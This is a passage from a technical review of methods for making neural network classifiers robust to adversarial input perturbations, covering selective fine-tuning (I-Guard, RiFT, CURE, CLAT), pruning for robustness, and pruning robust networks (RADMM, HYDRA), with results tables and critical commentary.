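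I-Guard collects training texts that the model classifies correctly until the attacker misspells them. It then compares how much each weight matters in the two versions:

$$\text{score}(w)=\sum_{\text{attacked}}\left|w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|-\sum_{\text{original}}\left|w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

I-Guard scores weights using the same product of weight and gradient that Xia and colleagues used to identify critical parameters. It repeats the calculation with different random groups of weights set to zero to approximate Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among cooperating players. I-Guard then takes the few hundred highest-scoring weights, unfreezes every part of the model that contains one, and trains those parts on original and attacked text.

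A misclassified text has a larger loss than a correctly classified one and tends to produce larger gradients throughout the model. The highest scores may therefore go to weights that matter for most texts rather than weights specifically responsible for the errors.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on original and attacked text:

| Task and attack | No defence | Full adversarial training | I-Guard | Weights retrained by I-Guard |
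|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, phonetic | 71.6% / 51.2% | 71.4% / 75.2% | 69.3% / 69.8% | 22% |
| Fact-checking, leet | 71.6% / 49.9% | 71.6% / 76.9% | 72.1% / 74.8% | 26% |
| Sentiment, phonetic | 67.3% / 40.5% | 67.1% / 60.4% | 68.0% / 56.3% | 29% |
| Sentiment, leet | 67.3% / 40.3% | 65.7% / 72.2% | 67.8% / 67.1% | 28% |

I-Guard improved accuracy on both attacked and original text in three of the four tests compared with no defence. Compared with full adversarial training, it scored two to five points lower on attacked text and up to two points higher on original text, except in the first test, where it scored lower on both.

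The figures in the table measure how well the defended model tolerates a certain kind of misspelling, not robust accuracy in the usual sense. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave a text unchanged if the model already gets it wrong. Several of the models in the table did better on attacked text than on the original, which suggests that the misspellings were not chosen to fool the defended model. The tolerance extended to other kinds of misspelling. When letters were deleted from the fact-checking texts, accuracy was 68.1% with I-Guard and 49.8% without it.

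Mamta and Cocarascu compared I-Guard with random selection for sentiment under the leet attack. Retraining a random 30% of the weights on the same mixture of texts gave 67.6% on original text and 63.0% on attacked text. I-Guard reached 67.8% and 67.1%, so the choice of weights made a difference of about four points under attack. Some of that difference may arise because I-Guard unfreezes whole parts of the model, while the random version picked scattered weights.

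The number of retrained weights can be much smaller. For fact-checking with phonetic attacks, retraining only 0.016% of BERT's weights gave 67.9% on original text and 68.5% on attacked text, within 1.5 points of the main result. A single attention matrix contains about 0.5% of BERT's weights, so the retrained parts must have been much smaller, such as the layers that rescale values inside the network. The sentiment task needed more retrained weights. Under the phonetic attack, retraining 0.019% of the weights gave 48.3%, compared with 56.3% for the full method.

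For Llama, I-Guard works on adapters, small sets of added weights trained in place of the whole model. In all four tests, retraining 20 to 25 of the 224 adapters gave better accuracy on attacked text than retraining all of them. But this accuracy stayed below 43%, in tasks with only three possible answers.

### Does "critical" mean the same thing in each method?

RiFT retrains the layer with the lowest criticality and CLAT retrains the layers with the highest, which appears contradictory, but the two methods measure criticality differently. Gopal and colleagues write that retraining the layers with the lowest CLAT scores in some sense corresponds to RiFT. However, suppose one layer multiplies its input by 0.5 and the next multiplies its input by 4. CLAT's scores are 0.5 and 4, because the first layer dampens an attack and the second amplifies it. RiFT's scores are equal, because changing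 either number by 10% has the same effect on the output.

The two scores also rank layers differently in real networks. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the layer that RiFT rates as highly critical is in the last of the four blocks. The five layers with the highest CLAT scores are numbers 11, 10, 4, 2 and 12, all in the first three blocks if the numbers follow the order of the network. Under the same assumption, RiFT's least critical layer is number 9, which has the second-highest CLAT score on CIFAR-100. The rankings come from separately trained networks, so they are only roughly comparable.

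| Method | What a high score means | What it retrains | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiFT | Changing the layer could destroy robustness | The lowest-scoring layer | Clean images |
| CURE | The loss responds strongly to the weight | The highest-scoring 50–80% of weights in each layer | Clean and attacked images |
| CLAT | The layer amplifies an attack | The highest-scoring 5% or so of layers | Clean images, with a penalty for instability under attack |
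| I-Guard | The weight matters more for misclassified attacked text than for the original | Parts containing the highest-scoring weights | Original and attacked text |

RiFT and CURE are closer to true opposites. For a small change to the weights, the most that the loss can rise is

$$\mathrm{MRC}_l\approx 0.1\,\|\theta_l\|\,\|\nabla_{\theta_l}R\|$$

so RiFT looks for layers where the adversarial gradient is small relative to the size of the weights, while CURE updates the weights with the largest gradients. The approximation is rough, because a change of 10% is not small.

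The opposite choices make sense because the methods retrain on different data. RiFT uses clean images, which don't train a layer to stay robust, so it needs a layer that can change with little loss of robustness. CURE and I-Guard train on attacked inputs, so they need weights that can affect the network's output on those inputs. A direct test would calculate all the scores on one network, retrain each layer in turn with each kind of data, and see which score best predicts the changes in clean and robust accuracy.

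### Which methods improve both accuracies?

The table compares the image classifiers on CIFAR-10. RiFT's results are for PGD, because its paper's main results don't include AutoAttack. CURE's baseline is adversarial training at its most robust epoch, as listed by Gowda and colleagues.

| Method and network | Attack | Adversarial training, clean / robust | With the method, clean / robust | Boundary error |
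|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiFT, ResNet-18 | PGD, 10 steps | 81.46% / 53.63% | 83.44% / 53.65% | 27.8% → 29.8% |
| RiFT, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 87.41% / 55.40% | 87.89% / 55.41% | 32.0% → 32.5% |
| CURE, PreAct ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 82.50% / 48.21% | 86.54% / 50.23% | 34.3% → 36.3% |
| CURE, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 85.90% / 53.42% | 87.05% / 52.10% | 32.5% → 35.0% |
| CLAT, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 81.46% / 40.48% | 83.89% / 42.86% | 41.0% → 41.0% |
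| CLAT, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 87.41% / 51.50% | 88.97% / 52.88% | 35.9% → 36.1% |

RiFT raises clean accuracy but leaves robustness almost unchanged. Across three networks and three datasets, clean accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points, while the largest gain in robust accuracy was 0.1 points. The researchers selected the weights by their accuracy on the test set, which may inflate these small differences. The lack of AutoAttack results is a bigger concern, because training on clean images can make a network more confident, and PGD is unreliable against very confident networks.

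CURE improved both clean and robust accuracy on the smaller network. On the larger one, it gained 1.2 points of clean accuracy but lost 1.3 points of robustness. Gowda and colleagues rank methods mainly by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which can barely change when one rises and the other falls. With AutoAttack on the larger network, CURE has a harmonic mean of 65.19 and TRADES 65.17, although TRADES is almost a point more robust.

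CLAT improved both clean accuracy and robustness in every comparison with its own baselines. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 65.9% to 67.1% and its accuracy under PGD from 33.2% to 36.9%. It also worked on top of other defences. In an earlier version of the paper, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2024), adding CLAT to adversarial weight perturbation on a ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 78.4% to 79.0% and accuracy under PGD from 53.8% to 55.3%.

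However, some of CLAT's baselines are weak. Dong and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 had 83.8% accuracy on clean images and 47.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best epoch. It matched the CLAT network's clean accuracy and was almost five points more robust, even though Gopal and colleagues tested CLAT with a slightly smaller perturbation budget (0.03 instead of 8/255, or 0.031).

CLAT's advantage over RiFT is also uncertain. Several of the baseline and RiFT figures in CLAT's main comparison match the RiFT paper to two decimal places, although the two papers describe different budgets and numbers of attack steps. For WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, Gopal and colleagues report 62.35% clean accuracy for RiFT, just below CLAT's 62.38%. In the RiFT paper, 62.35% is the accuracy before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raises it to 64.56%.

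Boundary error did not fall noticeably in any row of the table, though CLAT lowered it by up to 3.6 points on some other networks. For RiFT, it rose as much as clean accuracy did, so on balance the extra images that RiFT's networks classify correctly are ones that an attacker can still alter to cause a misclassification, as Xu and colleagues found for rare images.

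## Does pruning make a network more robust?

Ordinary pruning removes parameters on the assumption that they hardly matter. Pruning for robustness relies on a stronger assumption, that some parts of a network amplify an attack and that removing them improves the network. Madaan and colleagues built a training method on this idea and got large gains. Results are much weaker for networks pruned without adversarial training, and a recent theory suggests that some kinds of pruning should make a network easier to attack.

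### Vulnerable features

A change to the input does no harm if some layer suppresses it before it reaches the output. Madaan and colleagues therefore look at what an attack does inside the network. They define a feature's vulnerability as the average distance it moves under attack:

$$v_{lk}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big|\,z_{lk}(x)-z_{lk}(x+\delta)\,\big|$$

where z_lk is the value of feature k in layer l, and δ is the attacker's change to the image x. A layer's vulnerability is the average over its features, and the network's is the average over its layers, leaving out the last.

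Here are two features on four images, with each feature's value before and after an attack:

| Image | Feature A | Shift | Feature B | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vulnerability | | 0.05 | | 0.30 |

If the layer has only these two features, its vulnerability is 0.175. Removing feature B fixes that feature's value at zero with or without an attack, so the layer's vulnerability falls to 0.025.

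The method, adversarial neural pruning with vulnerability suppression, starts from a network trained on clean images. It then trains a mask and the weights together. The mask has one entry for each filter or neuron. Each entry is random during training, and the method learns how likely it is to be on:

$$\min_{M}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta\odot M,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(M)\,\|\,p(M)\big)$$

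Here q is the learned distribution of masks, p is a fixed distribution that favours switching features off, and μ sets how much sparsity counts. A feature survives only if it lowers the loss on attacked images by enough to outweigh the second term. The weights minimise a different loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;J(\theta\odot M)+\lambda V$$

where J is the loss on clean and attacked images, V is the network's vulnerability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

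The mask's objective does not include vulnerability, although Madaan and colleagues describe the mask as pruning features with high vulnerability. A feature that changes a lot under attack will stay if the network classifies attacked images better with it than without it. Only the penalty acts on vulnerability directly, by adjusting weights.

### How much of the gain comes from pruning?

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used VGG-16, a plain 16-layer network, with a budget of 0.03. Robust accuracy is accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack with random restarts.

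| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.76% | 13.79% | 0.077 |
| Ordinary training with pruning | 92.91% | 14.30% | 0.037 |
| Adversarial training | 87.50% | 49.85% | 0.050 |
| Adversarial training from a normally trained network | 87.50% | 52.25% | 0.041 |
| Adversarial training with the penalty | 87.44% | 51.52% | 0.024 |
| Adversarial neural pruning | 88.36% | 55.63% | 0.022 |
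| Pruning and the penalty | 88.18% | 56.21% | 0.016 |

Pruning alone raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points over adversarial training and raised clean accuracy slightly. The penalty alone raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points, and the two together raised it by 6.4. The full method removed about 77% of the network's units and more than halved the arithmetic needed to classify an image.

Part of the gain comes from starting with a normally trained network. Adversarial training from the same starting point reached 52.25% without pruning, so pruning added only about 3.4 points. Every network trained for 200 epochs, and robust overfitting may have lowered the unpruned networks' scores. The gain also depends on how the method learns the mask. When Madaan and colleagues replaced their mask with one based on information theory, the full method reached 53.41%, only about 1.2 points above the 52.25% baseline.

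A control experiment by Madaan and colleagues supports learning the mask on attacked images. They pruned a network using clean images, froze the mask, and then trained the surviving features adversarially. This network was only marginally more robust than the unpruned one and had lower clean accuracy. The full method, which learns the mask on attacked images, did much better than both up to about 80% sparsity. Beyond that, clean and robust accuracy declined, which they attribute to lost capacity and the removal of robust features.

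The PGD tests were thorough, and robust accuracy was still 56.16% after 1,000 steps. The network also correctly classified 71.4% of adversarial images made using a different network. Such transferred attacks should be weaker than direct ones, and if they had been stronger, that would have suggested that the defence was only hiding its gradients. But PGD can fail however many steps it takes, and the experiments did not include AutoAttack, so the size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table.

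Lower vulnerability probably does not explain the gain either. The penalty and the pruning left the network with almost the same vulnerability (0.024 and 0.022), yet pruning gave four points more robustness. The normally trained and pruned network was less vulnerable by this measure than the adversarially trained one, but it classified only 14% of attacked images correctly. An adversarially trained network with random weights had a high vulnerability, 0.267, and a robust accuracy of 51.9%.

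The vulnerability measure V depends on the scale of the features, a problem that Wu and colleagues also had to allow for in adversarial weight perturbation. Halving a feature's value and doubling the weights applied to it halves its measured vulnerability but makes the network no harder to attack. Training with the penalty could lower V partly through this kind of rescaling.

### Vulnerable features and memorised examples

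A feature that memorises a single image can have low vulnerability, because vulnerability is an average over all the data. Suppose a feature responds to only one of 50,000 training images, changes by 5 when an attacker alters that image, and stays at zero on all the others even under attack. Its vulnerability is 5/50,000 = 0.0001, 500 times lower than that of feature A in the table above, so it would rank among the least vulnerable features in the network.

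The features with high scores are more likely to resemble the fragile but predictive ones that Ilyas and colleagues found. Removing them would then trade useful information for stability, as in the worked example at the start, rather than erase mistakes.

The pressure towards sparsity might still remove memorising features as a side effect, because a feature that helps with only one image is less likely to be kept. One could check this by mislabelling some training images and counting how many of the wrong labels the pruned network reproduces. Madaan and colleagues measured robustness, vulnerability and size, so their results are not evidence about memorisation either way.

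### Pruning without adversarial training

*On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) reports that pruning also helps networks that have never trained on an attack, as we would expect if harmful features were a large part of the problem. Jordao and Pedrini removed filters, layers or both from normally trained networks and fine-tuned the pruned networks on clean images. They then tested the networks on images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack, and on images with non-adversarial damage, either a black square over the middle or distortions such as blur.

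Removing 10% of the filters from ResNet-56, a deep and narrow network, raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM attack by 3.7 points. The best of five rules for choosing which filters to remove raised it by 4.3 points. Removing filters also raised accuracy by 0.6 points in a compact network for mobile devices, but lowered it by 2.2 points in VGG-16.

These gains start from a very low level. ResNet-56's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.3% at a budget of 8/255, under an attack much weaker than PGD. Madaan and colleagues found that ordinary pruning raised accuracy under PGD by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and left robust accuracy at 0% on MNIST.

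Jordao and Pedrini also found that the pruned network correctly classified 32.7% of the adversarial images prepared on the unpruned one. The unpruned network did about as well on images prepared on the pruned one, classifying 33.9% correctly. This suggests that FGSM attacks transfer imperfectly between networks, rather than that pruning protects them.

The results also do not suggest that pruning helped by removing particular harmful weights. When Jordao and Pedrini gave the smaller ResNet-56 new random weights and trained it from scratch, one version gained 3.6 points under FGSM, almost exactly what fine-tuning had given. The improvement evidently did not depend on which trained weights survived. In another test, they deleted one filter at a time without any retraining. For about 80% of the filters, deletion gave some improvement under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by no more than one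 point. Since deleting most filters had this effect, the improvement is hard to attribute to particular ones.

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, ran a more demanding test. They applied nine pruning methods to four networks that had not been adversarially trained. They pruned in rounds, training each network until it stopped improving, removing half of its remaining weights, and training it again. They used three iterative attacks. One limits the number of pixels changed, another limits the overall size of the change, and the third limits the change to each pixel.

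The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each round removed the smallest weights in the whole network.

| Weights kept | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.5/255 | PGD, budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.6% | 55.2% | 34.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.2% | 56.9% | 37.7% |
| 1/4 | 86.6% | 56.3% | 34.7% |
| 1/8 | 86.8% | 52.4% | 25.8% |
| 1/16 | 86.0% | 42.8% | 15.8% |

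Pruning barely changed clean accuracy, but at the larger attack budget the network with a sixteenth of its weights was less than half as robust as the full one. Removing half the weights improved robustness slightly. Merkle and colleagues averaged five runs but attacked only 256 images in each, so a gain of three points amounts to about eight images.

The gains matter less than the small perturbation budgets at which they were measured. The largest budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255, and it caused the unpruned network to misclassify about two-thirds of the images. Light pruning may make an undefended network slightly harder to fool with tiny changes, but it does not come close to replacing adversarial training.

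Merkle and colleagues offer an intuition for the small gains but did not test it. Adversarial examples may exploit "blind spots", regions with little training data, and light pruning might remove a disproportionate share of the parameters behind them. They also found an exception to the decline at high compression. Under the attack that limits the overall size of the change to the input, networks that had lost whole filters were often more robust than the unpruned network, even when few weights remained.

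### Sparse adversarial training

Pruning may be more useful during adversarial training than as a substitute for it. A smaller network has less capacity to fit its training images, so it might suffer less from robust overfitting. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Sparsity Winning Twice* by keeping networks sparse throughout adversarial training. They compared two approaches, both of which removed individual weights.

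The static approach, Robust Bird, fixes the mask before adversarial training begins. It trains the full network on clean images and identifies the smallest weights after each epoch. Once that set has almost stopped changing, usually early in training, the method prunes those weights, resets the rest to their initial values, and trains them adversarially.

In the dynamic approach, Flying Bird, the mask starts random and keeps changing. Every 2,000 updates, the method removes the smallest weights and restores an equal number of missing ones, choosing those with the largest gradients and starting them at zero. A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the number of weights. It prunes more if the gap between training and validation robustness keeps growing, and restores more if the validation loss stops improving.

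The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The last column is the difference between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images.

| Network | Sparsity | Best → last epoch | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 51.1% → 43.6% | 38.8 |
| Narrower network of the same size | 80% | 49.0% → 44.2% | 21.7 |
| Random mask | 80% | 49.3% → 44.0% | 25.7 |
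| Robust Bird | 80% | 50.2% → 46.1% | 23.4 |
| Flying Bird | 80% | 51.6% → 46.4% | 28.9 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% | 51.7% → 47.5% | 23.9 |
| Narrower network of the same size | 90% | 46.8% → 45.5% | 13.9 |
| Random mask | 90% | 47.1% → 45.0% | 15.1 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.1% → 46.6% | 16.6 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 51.0% → 48.1% | 20.1 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 50.9% → 49.3% | 15.2 |

Sparse networks usually lost less robustness late in training than the full network. With Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity, robustness fell by 1.6 points, compared with 7.5 for the full network. On Tiny ImageNet, at 80% sparsity, it fell by 1.3 points, compared with 5.1. But on a VGG-16, Robust Bird lost slightly more robustness between its best and last epochs than the full network did.

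The gap narrowed largely because the sparse networks fitted their training images less closely. At the end of training, robust accuracy on those images was about 82% for the full network (43.6 + 38.8) and about 64% for Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity. Random forgetting had a similar effect. Having fewer weights is enough to shrink the gap, since the narrower network had the smallest one.

How much robustness a network keeps depends on which weights are removed. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird's best epoch was almost four points more robust than a random mask's. But this does not show that the removed weights had memorised anything, since Flying Bird chooses weights only by their size and gradient.

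Under AutoAttack, the benefit is confined to networks that train for too long. These are the figures for CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity:

| Network | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 47.4% | 41.6% |
| Robust Bird | 45.9% | 42.5% |
| Flying Bird | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| Flying Bird+ | 47.1% | 44.1% |

At the best epoch, the full network was as robust as any of the sparse ones, to within a few tenths of a point. Early stopping therefore works as well as pruning, and the averaged network that Ramkumar and colleagues tested did better, at 49.9%. Chen and colleagues have a stronger case that sparsity saves computation. By their count, Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity needed 84% fewer arithmetic operations to train, although scattered zeros save little time on ordinary hardware.

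In Madaan and colleagues' control, a mask learned on clean images did poorly after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, however, Chen and colleagues found that masks from ordinary training worked slightly better than masks from adversarial training. The two studies used different networks, and Madaan and colleagues removed whole features while Chen and colleagues removed single weights. Whether the mask needs to account for attacks may depend on how coarse the pruning is.

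### How compression can create sensitive directions

A network is easy to compress if its weights are concentrated in a few neurons or a few directions. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that this concentration also helps an attacker. Their theory applies to such networks whether or not they have been pruned.

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. The matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure by how much. The largest one, σ₁, is the most that the layer can amplify any change to its input. Consider two layers with four singular values each and the same overall size, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

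| Singular values | Overall size | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |

The second layer is much easier to compress because all its information lies along one direction. But an attacker who finds that direction gets twice the effect with the same budget.

The general result is a bound on the largest amplification:

$$\sigma_1\;\le\;\frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

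Here h is the number of singular values and k is the number compression would keep. The dropped values make up a share τ of the sum of all h, the smallest value kept is (1 − β) times the largest, σ₁, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F measures the overall size of W. In the proof, the k values kept add up to (1 − τ) times the sum of all h, and each is at least (1 − β)σ₁, so k(1 − β)σ₁ is at most (1 − τ) times that sum. The sum is at most √h‖W‖_F.

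The bound is 5 for the first layer in the table (k = 4), which is exact, and 20 for the second (k = 1), which is twice the true value. A more compressible layer has a smaller k and therefore a higher bound. The bound also rises if the values kept are very unequal.

To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the bounds for its layers, with a correction for the fact that the direction one layer stretches most is not always the direction the next one stretches most. For a two-class problem, this gives

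$$\text{loss under attack}\;\le\;\text{clean loss}+\epsilon\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|$$

where L̂ is the combined bound and C is the weights of the final layer.

An upper bound can show only that compressible networks might be vulnerable. Barsbey and colleagues also proved lower bounds on the amplification of a single layer, and they checked the combined bound on small MNIST networks. It was about ten times larger than the actual increase in loss under attack, but the two had a correlation of 0.947 as the networks became more compressible.

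### Testing the theory

The most controlled experiment used a one-layer MNIST network. Barsbey and colleagues penalised the sum of the layer's singular values and rescaled the layer after every update to keep the overall size of its weights constant. Penalising this sum concentrates the weights in a few directions. As the penalty grew, the network became easier to compress and much easier to attack. The attacks also lined up with the few directions that the layer amplified most, as the theory predicts.

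The pattern held for larger networks, for adversarially trained ones, and under AutoAttack. In one test, Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, on photographs of house numbers. They added a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero, and attacked the network with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

| Strength of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
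|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Clean accuracy fell by just over one point while robust accuracy fell by 30 points, so the drop in clean accuracy does not explain the vulnerability.

In another experiment, Barsbey and colleagues separated the effect of concentrated weights from the effect of large ones. A universal adversarial example is a single change that fools a network on many different images. If concentrated weights make the network sensitive to the same directions for every image, they should make universal attacks easier. Larger weights should help attacks on individual images without creating a shared direction. They found both effects. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than a fall in robustness alone, which could have many causes.

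They also pruned filters from two adversarially trained networks, one ordinary and one that they had trained to be compressible. At every level of pruning, the compressible network was less robust than the ordinary network had been before pruning. But when they removed many filters, the ordinary network lost accuracy faster. A network that must be very small may therefore have to be less robust even before pruning.

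### When sparsity helps and when it hurts

The theory conflicts less with the gains from pruning than it first appears to, because it compares networks whose weights have the same overall size, and pruning usually changes that size. When Barsbey and colleagues used an ordinary penalty on neurons without correcting for its effect on the size of the weights, robustness rose slightly at very low penalty strengths, probably because the weights shrank. It fell at higher strengths as the weights became more concentrated. Merkle and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall as they removed more weights.

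It also matters whether pruning removes single weights or whole neurons. As in the worked example at the start, an attacker who can change every input by up to ε can shift a neuron's output by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. Take two neurons of the same size:

- With weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is 2, and a budget of 0.1 can shift the output by 0.2.
- With weights (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum is 1, and the same budget can shift it by only 0.1.

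Zero weights within a neuron can therefore protect it from attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount. Barsbey and colleagues confirmed that a penalty favouring scattered zeros could offset the harm from concentrating weights in a few neurons. The penalty did not offset the harm when the weights were concentrated in a few directions and the limit was on the attack's total change to the image. Chen and colleagues removed individual weights and tested against attacks with a per-pixel limit, where sparsity can help according to the theory.

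The gains that Madaan and colleagues report are harder to explain, because they removed whole features. Their training may counteract the danger, since both the mask and the weights are trained on attacked images and the penalty discourages the network from amplifying an attack. Barsbey and colleagues examined two other methods that prune larger structures while preserving robustness. Both kept the layers' maximum amplification below that of ordinarily pruned networks, though neither is designed to do so. In one comparison the baseline had no adversarial training, which might account for the difference, but the other method uses no adversarial training at all. Measuring maximum amplification in the networks of Madaan and colleagues would show whether they avoid the problem in the same way.

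The theory does not obviously explain Merkle and colleagues' finding that removing filters often helped against attacks that limit the overall change to the input. At high compression, removing random filters worked better than removing the smallest. This may be because random removal does not favour the filters that already dominate, but neither study tested this explanation.

If concentration is the problem, limiting it should make compression safer. Barsbey and colleagues tried penalising differences in size among the largest filters during training. They also removed filters so that every layer lost the same share of its total weight, instead of the same number of filters. Both changes improved clean and robust accuracy after pruning. The researchers doubt that such measures can remove the danger completely, and suggest combining moderate pruning with other kinds of compression, such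 as storing each weight with fewer digits.

### Weights that fail in hardware

On some chips, a defect can leave a weight stuck at zero, which is like random pruning without retraining. Dangarikar and Merkel simulated such faults in their small MNIST network by setting random weights to zero, a tenth at a time. Adversarially trained networks began to lose clean accuracy at lower fault rates than normally trained ones, and the difference became clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed.

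Pruning beforehand did not clearly make the adversarially trained networks more fragile. With 40% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, average clean accuracy was 70% for the unpruned network, 94% for one pruned to 40% sparsity, and 72% for one pruned to 80% sparsity. But each setting had only five runs, and the unpruned network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 31 points. With 80% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, every network's accuracy was close to chance.

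## How can a robust network be pruned without losing its robustness?

A company that wants to run a robust classifier on a phone needs to know which weights the network can do without, not whether any of them are harmful. Of the 26 methods in the survey by Piras and colleagues, 15 start with a trained robust network, choose a mask, and in most cases fine-tune the remaining weights. Six, including Robust Bird, prune before the main training run, and five, including Flying Bird, prune during it.

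### Why not train a small network?

Adversarially training a small network from scratch often works badly, though it would be simpler than pruning a larger one. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried it on MNIST in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*. Their smallest network reached 98.3% clean accuracy with ordinary training but only 11.35% with adversarial training, the score for calling every digit a 1. New random starts and other optimisers rarely helped. A network four times as wide trained well adversarially, reaching 98.2% clean accuracy and 91.4% under PGD. When they pruned it to the smallest size, it kept 96.2% clean accuracy and 89.4% under PGD.

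The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues' smallest ResNet reached 34.4% accuracy under PGD when trained from scratch and 37.9% when pruned from a network twice as wide. Starting from a network 16 times as wide raised this only to 38.0%. They suggest that adversarial training needs spare parameters to find a good solution, but that many of them can be removed afterwards. They also found that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero than normally trained ones, which makes them harder to prune.

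### Too many masks

There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 weights out of 100. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, the number of ways to keep a tenth of them has about 1.6 million digits, so trying them all is impossible. Judging the weights one at a time is unreliable, because if two weights do the same job, each looks dispensable while the other is present. Gradient descent can handle millions of parameters, but it requires values that can change by small amounts, and each entry in a pruning mask must be either 0 (remove the weight) or 1 (keep it).

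Removing the smallest weights avoids the problem of optimizing a mask because it ignores the loss. More elaborate methods replace the mask with something gradient descent can optimize, or estimate how much removing each weight would increase the loss.

### Constrained optimisation

Ye and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), and their method is usually called RADMM. It keeps two copies of the weights. The copy θ can take any values and trains on attacked images, while the copy z must have the required number of zeros. A third set of numbers, u, keeps a running total of the gap between them. The method repeats three steps:

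$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|_2^2, \qquad z \leftarrow \Pi(\theta+u), \qquad u \leftarrow u+\theta-z$$

where L_adv is the loss on attacked images, ρ sets how strongly the two copies attract each other, and Π keeps the largest entries in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose that θ is (0.9, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1), u starts at zero, and two weights can be kept. Then z is (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0), and u becomes (0, 0, 0.4, 0.1). The next round of training pulls the last two weights downwards. The weight of 0.4 might fall to 0.05 if it isn't needed. Adding its entry in u gives 0.45, which is less than the second weight's magnitude of 0.5, so it stays out of z. If the loss on attacked images keeps it at 0.4, the sum is 0.8, and it replaces the weight of −0.5 in z. The final choice still depends on size, but only after training has had a chance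 to shrink the weights that aren't needed for robustness.

### Learned importance scores

The rule of removing small weights comes from ordinary training and may not suit robust networks. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives every weight a score and learns the scores by minimising the loss on attacked images, while the weights themselves stay fixed. A mask keeps the weights with the largest scores, and the network makes predictions using only those. Each update changes every score as if the mask varied smoothly with it, so a weight that is out of use can return. After 20 epochs the mask becomes final, and the remaining weights go through another 100 epochs of adversarial training.

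The starting scores were crucial. HYDRA makes them proportional to the weights, so the search begins with roughly the same weights that magnitude pruning would keep. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Extra unlabelled training images helped the unpruned network reach 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% under PGD.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
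|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores, starting from the weights | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |
| Learned scores, starting at random | 75.3% / 44.9% | 72.4% / 42.1% | 66.3% / 36.5% |
| Removing the smallest weights | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

Learning the scores improved robustness over magnitude pruning by less than two points at 90% sparsity and by more than seven at 99%. Sehwag and colleagues found that HYDRA, like magnitude pruning, removed nearly all the smallest weights, but it kept some fairly small ones and removed larger ones instead.

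### A different sparsity for each layer

RADMM and HYDRA remove the same share of weights from every layer, which is risky when the layers differ greatly in size. The first layer of a VGG-16 has only 1,728 weights, so 99.9% sparsity would leave about two. Zhao and Wressnegger (2023), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, found that a competing method had left exactly two, which they blamed for reducing its network to random guessing.

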